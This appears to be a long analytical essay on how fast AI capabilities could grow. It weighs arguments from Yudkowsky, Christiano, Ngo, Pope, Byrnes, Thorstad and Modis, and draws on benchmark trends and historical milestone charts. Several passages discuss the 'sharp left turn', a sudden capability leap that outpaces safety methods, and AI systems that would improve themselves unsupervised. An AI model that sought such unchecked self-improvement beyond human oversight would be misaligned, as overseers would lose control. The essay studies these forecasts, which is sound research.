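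Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly over the history of any planet that produces intelligence. If there were five of them in Earth's 4.5 billion years, the chance that a particular one took five million years or less, roughly the time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, would be about 0.6 per cent. For fifty million years or less, the chance would be about 5 per cent; Yudkowsky gives fifty million years as the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans. He concludes that any hard steps probably came earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of multicellular organisms.

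Observer selection thus undermines the claim that intelligence was bound to evolve, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the last stretch was easy for evolution. It also does not settle how hard intelligence is to engineer, since steps that were hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. And it does not distort measurements of present AI systems, because people would be here to take the measurements whether or not a takeoff was coming.

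### The proportionality thesis

Even perfect knowledge of human origins would not show how much each generation of machines could improve the next. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes that a gain in a machine's intelligence brings a proportional gain in the intelligence of the machines it can design. A small departure from this assumption completely changes the result.

Suppose the first machine to surpass people is 10 per cent more intelligent than a person. If each later generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 73rd will be more than a thousand times as intelligent as a person. But if each improvement is nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), no machine will ever reach 2.7 times the human level. After three generations, the machines in the two cases would be 33 and 30 per cent above human level, so it would be hard to tell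 from early results which case applied.

The thesis also does not specify how long a generation takes. Seventy-three generations would take about 17 months at one a week, but 73 years at one a year.

Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis may even be too cautious. He considers Alan Turing's advantage in intelligence over an average person relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains stay proportional over many generations. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were cleverer than Turing but far worse at designing such machines, so intelligence is not the same as skill in designing them. Both objections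 are sound and leave the thesis without much support, though they do not show that it is false.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad goes further than suspending judgement and considers a singularity so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. He takes this view partly because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

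He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won more than forty US drug approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more money and people into research.

The semiconductor case can support either side. Research became much less productive, but chips still improved exponentially because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. AI systems might increase research effort far more than companies could by hiring people. Thorstad replies that ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but progress slows only if difficulty rises faster than effort, and his figures on drugs and chips don't show which would rise faster in AI research.

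Like Vinding, Thorstad expects that the stages AI cannot speed up will limit progress. But even if these stages made up a tenth of the process, AI could still fit up to a decade of progress into a year.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

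Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, however. On the Elo scale for chess, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises linearly improves their odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence that would show which scale is right. This is also a problem for Chalmers, because "10 per cent more intelligent" has no clear meaning without such a unit.

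Thorstad rejects a narrower claim than a takeoff, that growth in machine intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is slower than most advocates of a singularity have in mind, but it would still be a takeoff. His demand for extraordinary evidence also depends on the reference class. Explosive growth looks very unlikely if we start from populations and technologies that levelled off, but less so if we start from human evolution.

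### Several routes to a takeoff

Another reply to these doubts is that a takeoff could happen in more than one way, so an obstacle on one route might not block the others. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) reviews the evidence on whether human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI. Yudkowsky describes several ways a takeoff could begin. Researchers might make a breakthrough that lets an AI redesign its own algorithms. A population of self-modifying programs might produce a lasting series of improvements by chance. Or someone might run existing methods on an unprecedented amount of computing power.

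If four independent routes each had a 20 per cent chance of producing a takeoff, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59 per cent. But the routes may share a requirement. Suppose all four need returns to research to stay high, and there is only a 30 per cent chance that they will. If each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, and the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one produces a takeoff falls to about 30 per cent. Having several routes raises the chance of a takeoff, but by much less if Thorstad's doubts about growth apply to all of them.

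### Predicting long-term technological change

Long-range forecasts have been wrong both when they predicted accelerating progress and when they predicted that growth would level off. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal extraction and later extended it to thought itself. He expected the rate of progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but internet use in the United States has since reached around 92 per cent.

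The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. Transformationalists disagree about whether this change is certain or only probable. Some skeptics offer rival long-range forecasts, while others think nobody can make useful ones. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and expected them to be modest.

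They trace the dispute to three questions:

- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people recognise it if it were?
- How far back should forecasters look for trends, and how far ahead should they extend them?
- Will innovations come faster than new bottlenecks, at about the same rate, or more slowly?

If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next easier and progress accelerates. If the two stay in balance, growth is steady. If bottlenecks outpace innovations, technology stagnates.

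Fisher and Severini's claim that none of these questions is open to scientific proof seems too strong. A machine that designs better chips would speed up progress whether or not philosophers agreed to call it intelligent. Economists can also measure part of the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, and Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But we can't tell from this estimate whether progress will slow in the same way once machines do most of the research.

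Their other main point is that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that think advanced AI is certain to arrive have a strong reason to race for it. In this view, if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This explanation weakens the claim of inevitability in its strongest sense, that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, because it makes the outcome depend on what people believe.

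### The spread of informed opinion

Surveys show wide uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how fast it would then improve. Thorstad cites two surveys from 2016. In one, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90 per cent chance within a century. In the other, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, the corresponding median dates were 2050 and 2070. These figures are ten years old and may never have represented the field well. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied, and that those who already took human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to reply.

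Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons behind such differences. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged that 82 per cent of these pairs were contradictory, compared with 37 per cent for arguments about jobs.

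The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. These results suggest that much of the dispute is about causes and forecasts, which new evidence could help to resolve. However, the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and existential risk is a broader subject than takeoff speed.

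### Why "unsettled" does not mean "unlikely"

Someone who suspends judgement should give some weight to both a fast takeoff and a slow one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, instead treats the lack of an intelligence explosion so far as evidence that one is unlikely. He argues that no AI system has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that people devised every major advance in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025.

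The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an explosion was to have happened by now if AI can produce one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can produce an explosion. If that explosion had a 90 per cent chance of occurring by 2025, its absence should lower their estimate to about 9 per cent. If it had only a 20 per cent chance, their estimate should fall only to 44 per cent. Good expected an explosion only after machines surpassed people at designing machines, so its absence before that point is weak evidence against his theory.

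El Louadi also reports that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He interprets this as diminishing returns. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach it, even if the models are improving as fast as before.

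Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples of AI already doing part of AI research, such as helping to write code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. Leading companies both hope and fear that handing over more of this work could radically speed up progress. As AI does more of it, a continued lack of acceleration would be stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion than it was in 2025.

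## Whether human evolution is a guide to how machines improve

Much of the case for a sudden takeoff rests on a comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans have built cities and flown to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a small improvement to a mind can greatly increase its power. Christiano, his opponent in the 2021 debate, accepts that this happened to humans but doubts that it is a good guide to machines, because AI developers optimize for usefulness and natural selection did not.

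### Christiano's argument

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano points out that the problems a chimpanzee faces have little to do with designing technology, doing science or building up a culture. The abilities a chimpanzee needs overlap a little with the ones these activities need, which is why humans could evolve at all. But natural selection was not mainly favouring chimpanzees that were good at these activities, so simple changes might well have made them much better at them.

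Selection can also shift as animals and their surroundings change, so a skill that once brought little benefit may begin to bring a lot. Suppose that ten easy mutations would each improve an animal's ability to learn from others, and that selection can spread one every 10,000 years. If selection favours the ability from the start, the improvements arrive early, in an animal with too little memory and dexterity to benefit much from them. If selection favours it only after five million years of other improvements, all ten arrive within 100,000 years, in an animal that can use them immediately. Only the second case looks like a leap, even though the mutations are equally easy in both.

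Christiano adds that natural selection has no foresight and acts on individuals. Shared knowledge greatly benefits a group over many generations, but someone who teaches the young gains little from doing so.

He thinks AI developers are in a different position because they want useful systems at every stage. If some general ability made an AI much more useful, they would build in a crude version as soon as they could, even if it made the system slower or more expensive. He therefore expects usefulness to rise smoothly, although features that nobody is trying to improve may change abruptly.

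Smooth growth can still be fast. Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent growth output takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a slower doubling to give warning, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI systems from affecting output much. Growth could then stay near 5 per cent until a far more powerful system ends ordinary economic life.

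In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky also called the 2018 essay an argument from ignorance. He said it gives a reason AI development might differ from evolution, then assumes that the difference will make progress smooth. He wanted Christiano to describe how much each kind of effort contributed to the rise of humans, then work out what the same relationships would imply for AI.

He did find it very plausible, as Christiano claimed, that AI will first become general in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he doubted that the next stage would be slow. Developers could quickly move such a system to a hundred times as many processors. It might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing computer code.

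Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, since a difference between two processes does not show how the new one will behave. But it also means that if Christiano's explanation of the human leap is right, the leap is weak evidence for a jump in AI, and Yudkowsky would need other reasons to expect one.

### Why other animals lack advanced culture

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reasoning in more detail in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He also coined the argument's current name, according to the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*.

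Ngo divides the skills behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as recognising faces, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. No other animal seems to have even a primitive language, although parrots can form words. He considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

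| Explanation for the lack of advanced culture | Ngo's credence | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until an animal's other abilities are near human level | 40% | Favours a rapid rise |
| Natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Favours Christiano |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other abilities are near human level | 15% | Favours a rapid rise |

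Culture may become useful abruptly because skills last much longer when individuals copy each other slightly more accurately. Larger social groups may also make culture more valuable. In either case, a species that improved steadily in other ways could reach a point where culture suddenly became useful, and this jump would have happened even if evolution had selected for culture from the beginning.

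There are also good reasons why selection might have neglected culture. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal able to use it would gain little. Speakers can lie, and listeners can take useful information without giving anything back. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and chimpanzees and other animals show some, perhaps because it began among relatives. Ngo finds it hard to see why culture did not spread in the same way if it would have been even more useful. He still gives neglect by selection the largest share, because he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees to have useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

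The explanation from complexity is the hardest to assess. Human infants learn language remarkably well, and this ability may have depended on earlier improvements in general cognition. If so, AI developers might struggle for years to give systems an important skill, then find it easy once the systems have the skills it depends on.

The two explanations that favour a rapid rise add up to 55 per cent. Ngo calls all these numbers very rough, and 55 per cent is too close to half to support either side much.

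### Could developers overlook something simple?

Ngo also reduces the argument to two questions, both of which need the answer yes if Christiano is right:

- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture? Ngo gives this 50 per cent.
- Will people continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems? He gives this 30 per cent.

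If the answers are independent, there is a 15 per cent chance that both are yes, so Ngo apparently gave the argument an 85 per cent chance of failing. Even if the answers tend to go together, the chance of failure is at least 70 per cent. One reader therefore asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he was criticising a rebuttal to one piece of support for the claim that AI will improve itself very quickly. Removing the rebuttal restores that support but adds nothing new, and most of the evidence about takeoff comes from other sources.

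The question about chimpanzees was also ambiguous. Commenters pointed out that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved. Ngo then explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture alone could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. He proposed a clearer version, in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's view implies that the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than human history was, while Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run this experiment, so the disagreement rests mostly on intuition.

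Ngo's doubts about developers have more evidence behind them. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones, yet neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Ngo also suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

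A neglected idea does not always cause a sudden jump in progress when someone takes it up. Ngo acknowledges that the research group AI Impacts found sudden jumps to be rare in other technologies. But he thinks AI may be different, because engineers choose only the broad design of a neural network and a training algorithm sets the details. Engineers understand those details poorly, which makes it easier to miss an important idea.

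The computing power available to AI researchers also grows while an idea goes unnoticed. Suppose an old method gains one point on a test for every tenfold increase in computing power, and a new method gains two. If researchers discover the new method with 100 units of computing power, their score rises from 2 to 4. If they discover it with a million units, their score rises from 6 to 12, a gain that would have taken six more tenfold increases with the old method. Ngo calls ideas and computing power complements when they reinforce each other like this. If computing power can instead replace ideas, its steady growth should smooth progress out. His best guess in 2020 was that AI had moved from the second case towards the first, but he was very uncertain.

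He also mentions a reason to expect smoother progress. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, so one missing ability can make its other talents useless. But people can supply whatever an AI lacks, so it can be useful before it masters a whole job.

### The target of selection

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that Ngo had focused on how skilfully people search for better designs, when Christiano's argument depends on what they select for. Shah would still expect a continuous takeoff even if people were as bad at improving designs as natural selection is, as long as they kept selecting AI systems for usefulness.

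He illustrated this with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity. After years of physics, the physicist learns algebra much faster than an ordinary beginner. A graph of their ability in algebra would show a sudden rise, but a graph of their ability in physics would not. The rise would not mean that the physicist had previously been bad at learning algebra, because they had not been trying to learn it. Shah thinks the human leap in culture was similar.

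This states Christiano's point better than comparing the cleverness of engineers with that of evolution. It also avoids implying, as Ngo's worry does, that worse researchers would cause larger jumps. Shah noted that deeper understanding can lead to more fundamental discoveries and therefore to jumps, as seems to have happened with nuclear weapons.

But developers cannot always train a system directly for usefulness. Ngo argues that they may train it on whatever they can easily measure and hope other abilities follow. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and the model learned many other tasks as a by-product. A training algorithm might then neglect an important ability for the same reason that natural selection did. Christiano acknowledges that such shifts often happen while a single system is training, but he does not expect them across the whole field, where developers compare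 systems and keep the useful ones.

How much that comparison smooths progress depends on how many systems there are to compare. If developers train a hundred models of gradually increasing size, they will probably find one with a weak version of any new ability. But if they train only two, one far larger than the other, the ability may be absent from the smaller and strong in the larger, and developers selecting for usefulness will have no intermediate model to choose.

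### Pope's argument about wasted learning

Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano and argues that the human leap is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. His essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) responds to people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's general abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with.

In Pope's account, an animal learns throughout its life, but all this learning disappears when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. In the same time, natural selection adjusts the genes once. Humans, however, began to pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

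On this explanation, the leap was large because so much had been wasted before it, and people could end that waste only once. Individual brains improved gradually before and after the leap.

AI developers waste far less than evolution does. They spend most of their computing power on training a single large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Even perfect reuse of their training would therefore bring a modest gain, far smaller than the billionfold reserve that Pope finds in evolution.

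He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems might contribute to AI research or gather their own new training data, perhaps by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects both to cause a smaller relative jump than culture did, and thinks present AI systems are a better guide to them than human history is.

Pope's biology is too simple, because young animals also learn by imitating their parents. Some learning passed from one generation to the next long before humans existed, and Pope has to explain why selection did not increase the amount. If passing on more knowledge brought little benefit until some other ability appeared, the human leap depended on that ability as well as on the wasted learning.

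### Does knowing the cause remove the evidence?

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes the claim that the human case has no bearing on AI. If human capabilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, almost everyone would have counted that as evidence for gradual progress in AI. Their sudden rise must therefore count at least slightly against gradual progress.

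The size of the effect depends on how well Pope's explanation accounts for the human leap. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that minds in general tend to improve in jumps. If the human leap was 80 per cent likely if they do and 60 per cent likely if they don't, learning about it should raise that estimate to 57 per cent. If the waste of learning made the leap equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Pope's conclusion therefore requires near certainty that he has found the whole cause.

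The response also argues that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff closely resemble human culture. People worked out how to train other people and created material for them to learn from. AI systems that improve AI research or collect training data would do much the same. This weakens Pope's contrast, although similar processes can still run at very different speeds.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thinks he has left out much of what makes culture powerful. According to Byrnes, scientific progress needs three things:

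- People have to produce ideas and pass them on.
- They have to recognise which ideas are good.
- They have to build further ideas on the good ones, without any fixed limit.

Pope discusses only the production and transmission of ideas. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. They could do this because they can sense which ideas are plausible, and they get better at this with practice.

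Some AI systems have learned in a comparable way. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at board games within days by playing against itself. But business strategy and philosophy lack the definite rules and winner of a game. Byrnes thought that the publicly available models of January 2025 could not yet judge ideas and permanently build on them to any significant degree, but he expected future systems to do so in every field. That would go beyond transmitting knowledge, and it would not stop after a single gain, as the recovery of wasted learning did.

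Pope had already answered part of this in the discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the version of his essay on another forum. He wrote that a system can teach itself if it is better at judging its own work than at producing it. Suppose it writes 100 proofs and only five are correct. If a reliable checker picks out those five, the system can train on them and get more proofs right next time. It can improve this way until it reaches the limit of its judgement, which may also improve.

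Another participant saw no reason why this kind of learning should improve more suddenly than anything else. The participant argued that developers had concentrated on human text because it was cheap and plentiful, and that self-directed learning already worked in a crude form and would probably get better through ordinary research. This seems a reasonable reply to the claim that independent learning must arrive suddenly, and Byrnes himself expects the change to take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years. But two years is a short time for such a change, so takeoff could still be fast even if independent learning doesn't arrive suddenly.

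*A lens on the sharp left turn* connects the two accounts through slack, or unused room for improvement. Pope finds slack in the learning that was lost with each generation. Byrnes imagines a designer who creates humans and leaves them alone for 100,000 years, so the slack comes from the lack of supervision. If Byrnes's comparison is the better one, the human case is relevant to AI systems that work unsupervised for long periods, even if their training wastes nothing.

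### Machines that start with human culture

The cultural intelligence hypothesis in psychology is another reason to doubt the comparison. According to this hypothesis, much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from the human ability to learn from others. Its supporters cite tests in which young children were much better than chimpanzees at imitation but only slightly better at remembering things or understanding physical objects.

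Among early humans, as Gloor also argued, culture and the ability to use it each made the other more valuable. Developers trained language models on a huge body of human writing from the start and rewarded them throughout for using it, so the models did not have to wait for this feedback to begin. The amount of human knowledge does not suddenly increase when a model gets slightly better at reading, at least until AI systems contribute much of that knowledge themselves. On this view, the human leap has no close counterpart in the training of language models.

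The best reply is that a system can read a culture's knowledge without being able to make full use of it. A participant in the discussion of Pope's essay imagined copying his mind at age 12 and giving the copies 1,000 years to study the internet. He doubted they would produce much of value. Copies of his mind at 19 might do far better, because they would know how to plan their studies, divide up the work and tell good sources from bad. A modest improvement in judgement could therefore let a system learn much more from the same material.

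Some of this benefit is likely to arrive gradually, because a model's judgement can be useful before the model is fully mature. Developers can use today's models to select better training material for the next ones. Reading alone also cannot take a machine far beyond what people have already written. To go further, it would need the ability Byrnes emphasises, to find new ideas and judge them.

### What the benchmarks show

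AI's own record is a more direct test of whether progress is continuous. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at 167 in September 2026.

The rise has been steady since 2024 but was slower before then. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. A forecaster who added 15 points a year to GPT-5's score would have expected a score of about 166 after thirteen months, within a point of what GPT-6 Astra achieved.

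Results on one difficult benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, look completely different. It is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software that the foundation considers fair for comparing models, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

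Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. A model's benchmark score stays low while nearly all the tasks are too hard for it, and rises little further once nearly all of them are easy. In between, a modest gain in ability can raise the score a lot. The table below shows three invented tests of increasing difficulty. The model's underlying ability rises by the same amount every month, and its score on each test follows the same S-shaped curve.

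| Month | Easiest test | Middle test | Hardest test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 33% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 67% |
| 12 | 100% | 99.8% | 50% | 83% |

On the middle test alone, there is almost no progress for three months and then a rise from 5 to 95 per cent over the next six. The average rises by about 17 points every three months. Epoch's method is more elaborate than a simple average, but combining tests of different difficulty has a similar smoothing effect. Scores on new benchmarks also tend to start near zero because the designers want tasks that current models cannot do.

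The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this explanation fairly well. If each score is treated as a chance of success, the odds of success were 1 to 199 in March, about 1 to 2.3 in July and about 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds rose about 86-fold in the roughly four months to 24 July and nearly fourfold in the six weeks to 3 September, which is close to a tripling each month in both periods. But three scores cannot establish a trend, and no model took the test before 2026, so nobody can say whether this pace was a break from an earlier one.

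The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set of software and 99.9 per cent on the same day with another, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. This somewhat supports Ngo's idea that a simple change can have a large effect. But OpenAI had already built these features, so researchers had not overlooked them for years. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to other work.

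Overall, the index favours Christiano's expectation of continuous progress. A sudden rise of 40 points would have counted against him, so the steady rise counts somewhat in his favour. But progress can be continuous and still surprise people, as it did in 2024, when the index went from rising by about 8 points a year to rising by 15. A forecaster who extended the earlier rate from April 2024 to September 2026 would have expected a gain of about 19 points, roughly half of what the new rate would bring.

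The index also measures performance on tests, which need not rise at the same rate as usefulness or power over the world. A smooth record also doesn't rule out a threshold that AI has not reached. In a discussion under *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, one participant took smooth progress as a reason for optimism. Byrnes replied that this amounted to saying no sharp left turn would ever happen because none had happened yet, though he admitted he was being uncharitable. The benchmarks are good evidence about systems that people design and train, but weaker evidence about systems that do most of the design and training themselves.

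## Whether the long record of technology shows a law of acceleration

AI benchmarks cover only a few years. Kurzweil relies on a much longer record, in which evolution and then technology have sped up for billions of years, and he expects AI to continue the trend. Some economists find a similar acceleration in estimates of world population and output over thousands of years.

### Where the milestones came from

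Kurzweil's milestone chart plots each event's age against the time until the next one. He cites the fifteen lists he used as evidence that the chart's straight line does not depend on his own choice of events.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected those lists for his own work. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he admits that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One list came without dates, which he filled in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He says the other twelve lists heavily biased both. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's list gave dates for the whole period from the big bang to the twentieth century.

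Modis sorted the 302 events on the lists into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as one milestone. One cluster contains the first mammals, the first birds, the first dinosaurs and the first use of tools. The date of a milestone is generally an average, so it depends on which events go into the cluster. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses a shorter list that begins with fire, and some of its dates are very different:

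| Milestone | Years before 2000, 2012 list | Years before 2000, 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken language | 2,200,000 | 300,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 300,000 |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 700,000 |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 10,070 |

On the 2012 list, people tamed fire long after *Homo sapiens* appeared. On the 2026 list, they did so 400,000 years earlier.

Critics also complain about what Kurzweil's chart leaves out. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil's Exponential Mythology* (2009) cites the absence of aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and spaceflight. But adding these modern inventions would make the acceleration look stronger, because it would shorten the recent gaps between events. Missing ancient events are a more serious problem for Kurzweil, because adding them would shorten the early gaps and make the acceleration look weaker.

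Another problem is that humans share most of the biological milestones with species that never invented anything. Cattle, for example, descend from the same early cells and early mammals as people do, so their ancestors passed most of the same milestones at the same time. A chart of their history would look the same as the human one for most of its length.

### Why recent events are easier to list

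People know far more about the last century than about any century of the Stone Age, so they can name more of its important events. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber finds that the intervals between notable events have shrunk exponentially over 40,000 years, but asks whether this is only a by-product of how people remember the past. Modis raises the same doubt about his own data. Someone once told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would agree in a thousand years.

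The way people remember events could produce Kurzweil's line. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but people remember only one from each doubling of age, for example those from 15, 30, 60 and 120 years ago. The gap between each remembered event and the next is then always half the earlier event's age. These gaps form a straight line when plotted against age on two logarithmic axes, even though the rate of events never changed.

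Modis's 28 milestones come close to this pattern. In 26 of the 27 gaps between them, the wait for the next milestone was between 35 and 75 per cent of the earlier milestone's age in 2000. The chart therefore cannot show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of fading memory. Some of it must be real, since stone tools stayed simple for more than two million years and no modern technology has changed so slowly. But this evidence comes from comparing the tools themselves and does not give a rate that anyone could extend into the future.

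In 2005, the journalist Kevin Drum pointed out in the *Washington Monthly* that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, and that its only purpose is to show past acceleration. But if fading memory can produce the same line, the chart is weak evidence even of past acceleration.

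Kelly thinks the general course of invention is inevitable but rejects the idea of a special date. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. An exponential curve looks almost vertical wherever the graph ends. Kelly is right that the shape of the curve does not pick out a date, but a machine that can do AI research would still arrive in a particular year, even if the curve had no visible bend there.

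### Modis's case for S-curves

Modis thinks that no natural growth stays exponential. He uses the logistic curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains before a ceiling. If *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness, then

*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + exp[−α(*t* − *t*₀)]).

Early on, this S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. If the ceiling is 100 and α = 0.1, then thirty years before the midpoint the S-curve is at 4.7 and the matching exponential is at 5.0. At the midpoint they are at 50 and 100, and ten years later they are at 73 and 272.

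Modis reckons that the difference becomes obvious when growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. He also argues that a growing process doesn't seriously affect society until it reaches about 10 per cent. Since Kurzweil says that his trends are now starting to transform society, Modis concludes that they can grow only about tenfold more. This conclusion depends heavily on the 10 per cent rule, which he supports with a few examples, such as American oil production. A technology with a very high ceiling could transform society long before reaching a tenth of it.

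The ceiling is also very hard to estimate. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which he said might be wrong by 75 per cent. Using data from 1950 onwards, he expects the population to level off at around 9 billion, a ceiling nearly 200 times smaller. *Sigmoids behaving badly* explains that data from the period of rapid growth contain little information about the forces that will slow it, so S-curve forecasts tend to be poor until growth has passed its midpoint.

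To test his approach on the milestones, Modis assumed that they were all equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a milestone followed by a short wait must have brought a large change. He then fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve, which is the growth rate of an S-curve, to the resulting figures for change. The bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, but it has an extra adjustable number and can imitate an exponential, so it could hardly have fitted worse.

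The forecasts gave a better test. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The bell-shaped curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis notes in an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the early milestones had appeared, so the exponential was clearly wrong.

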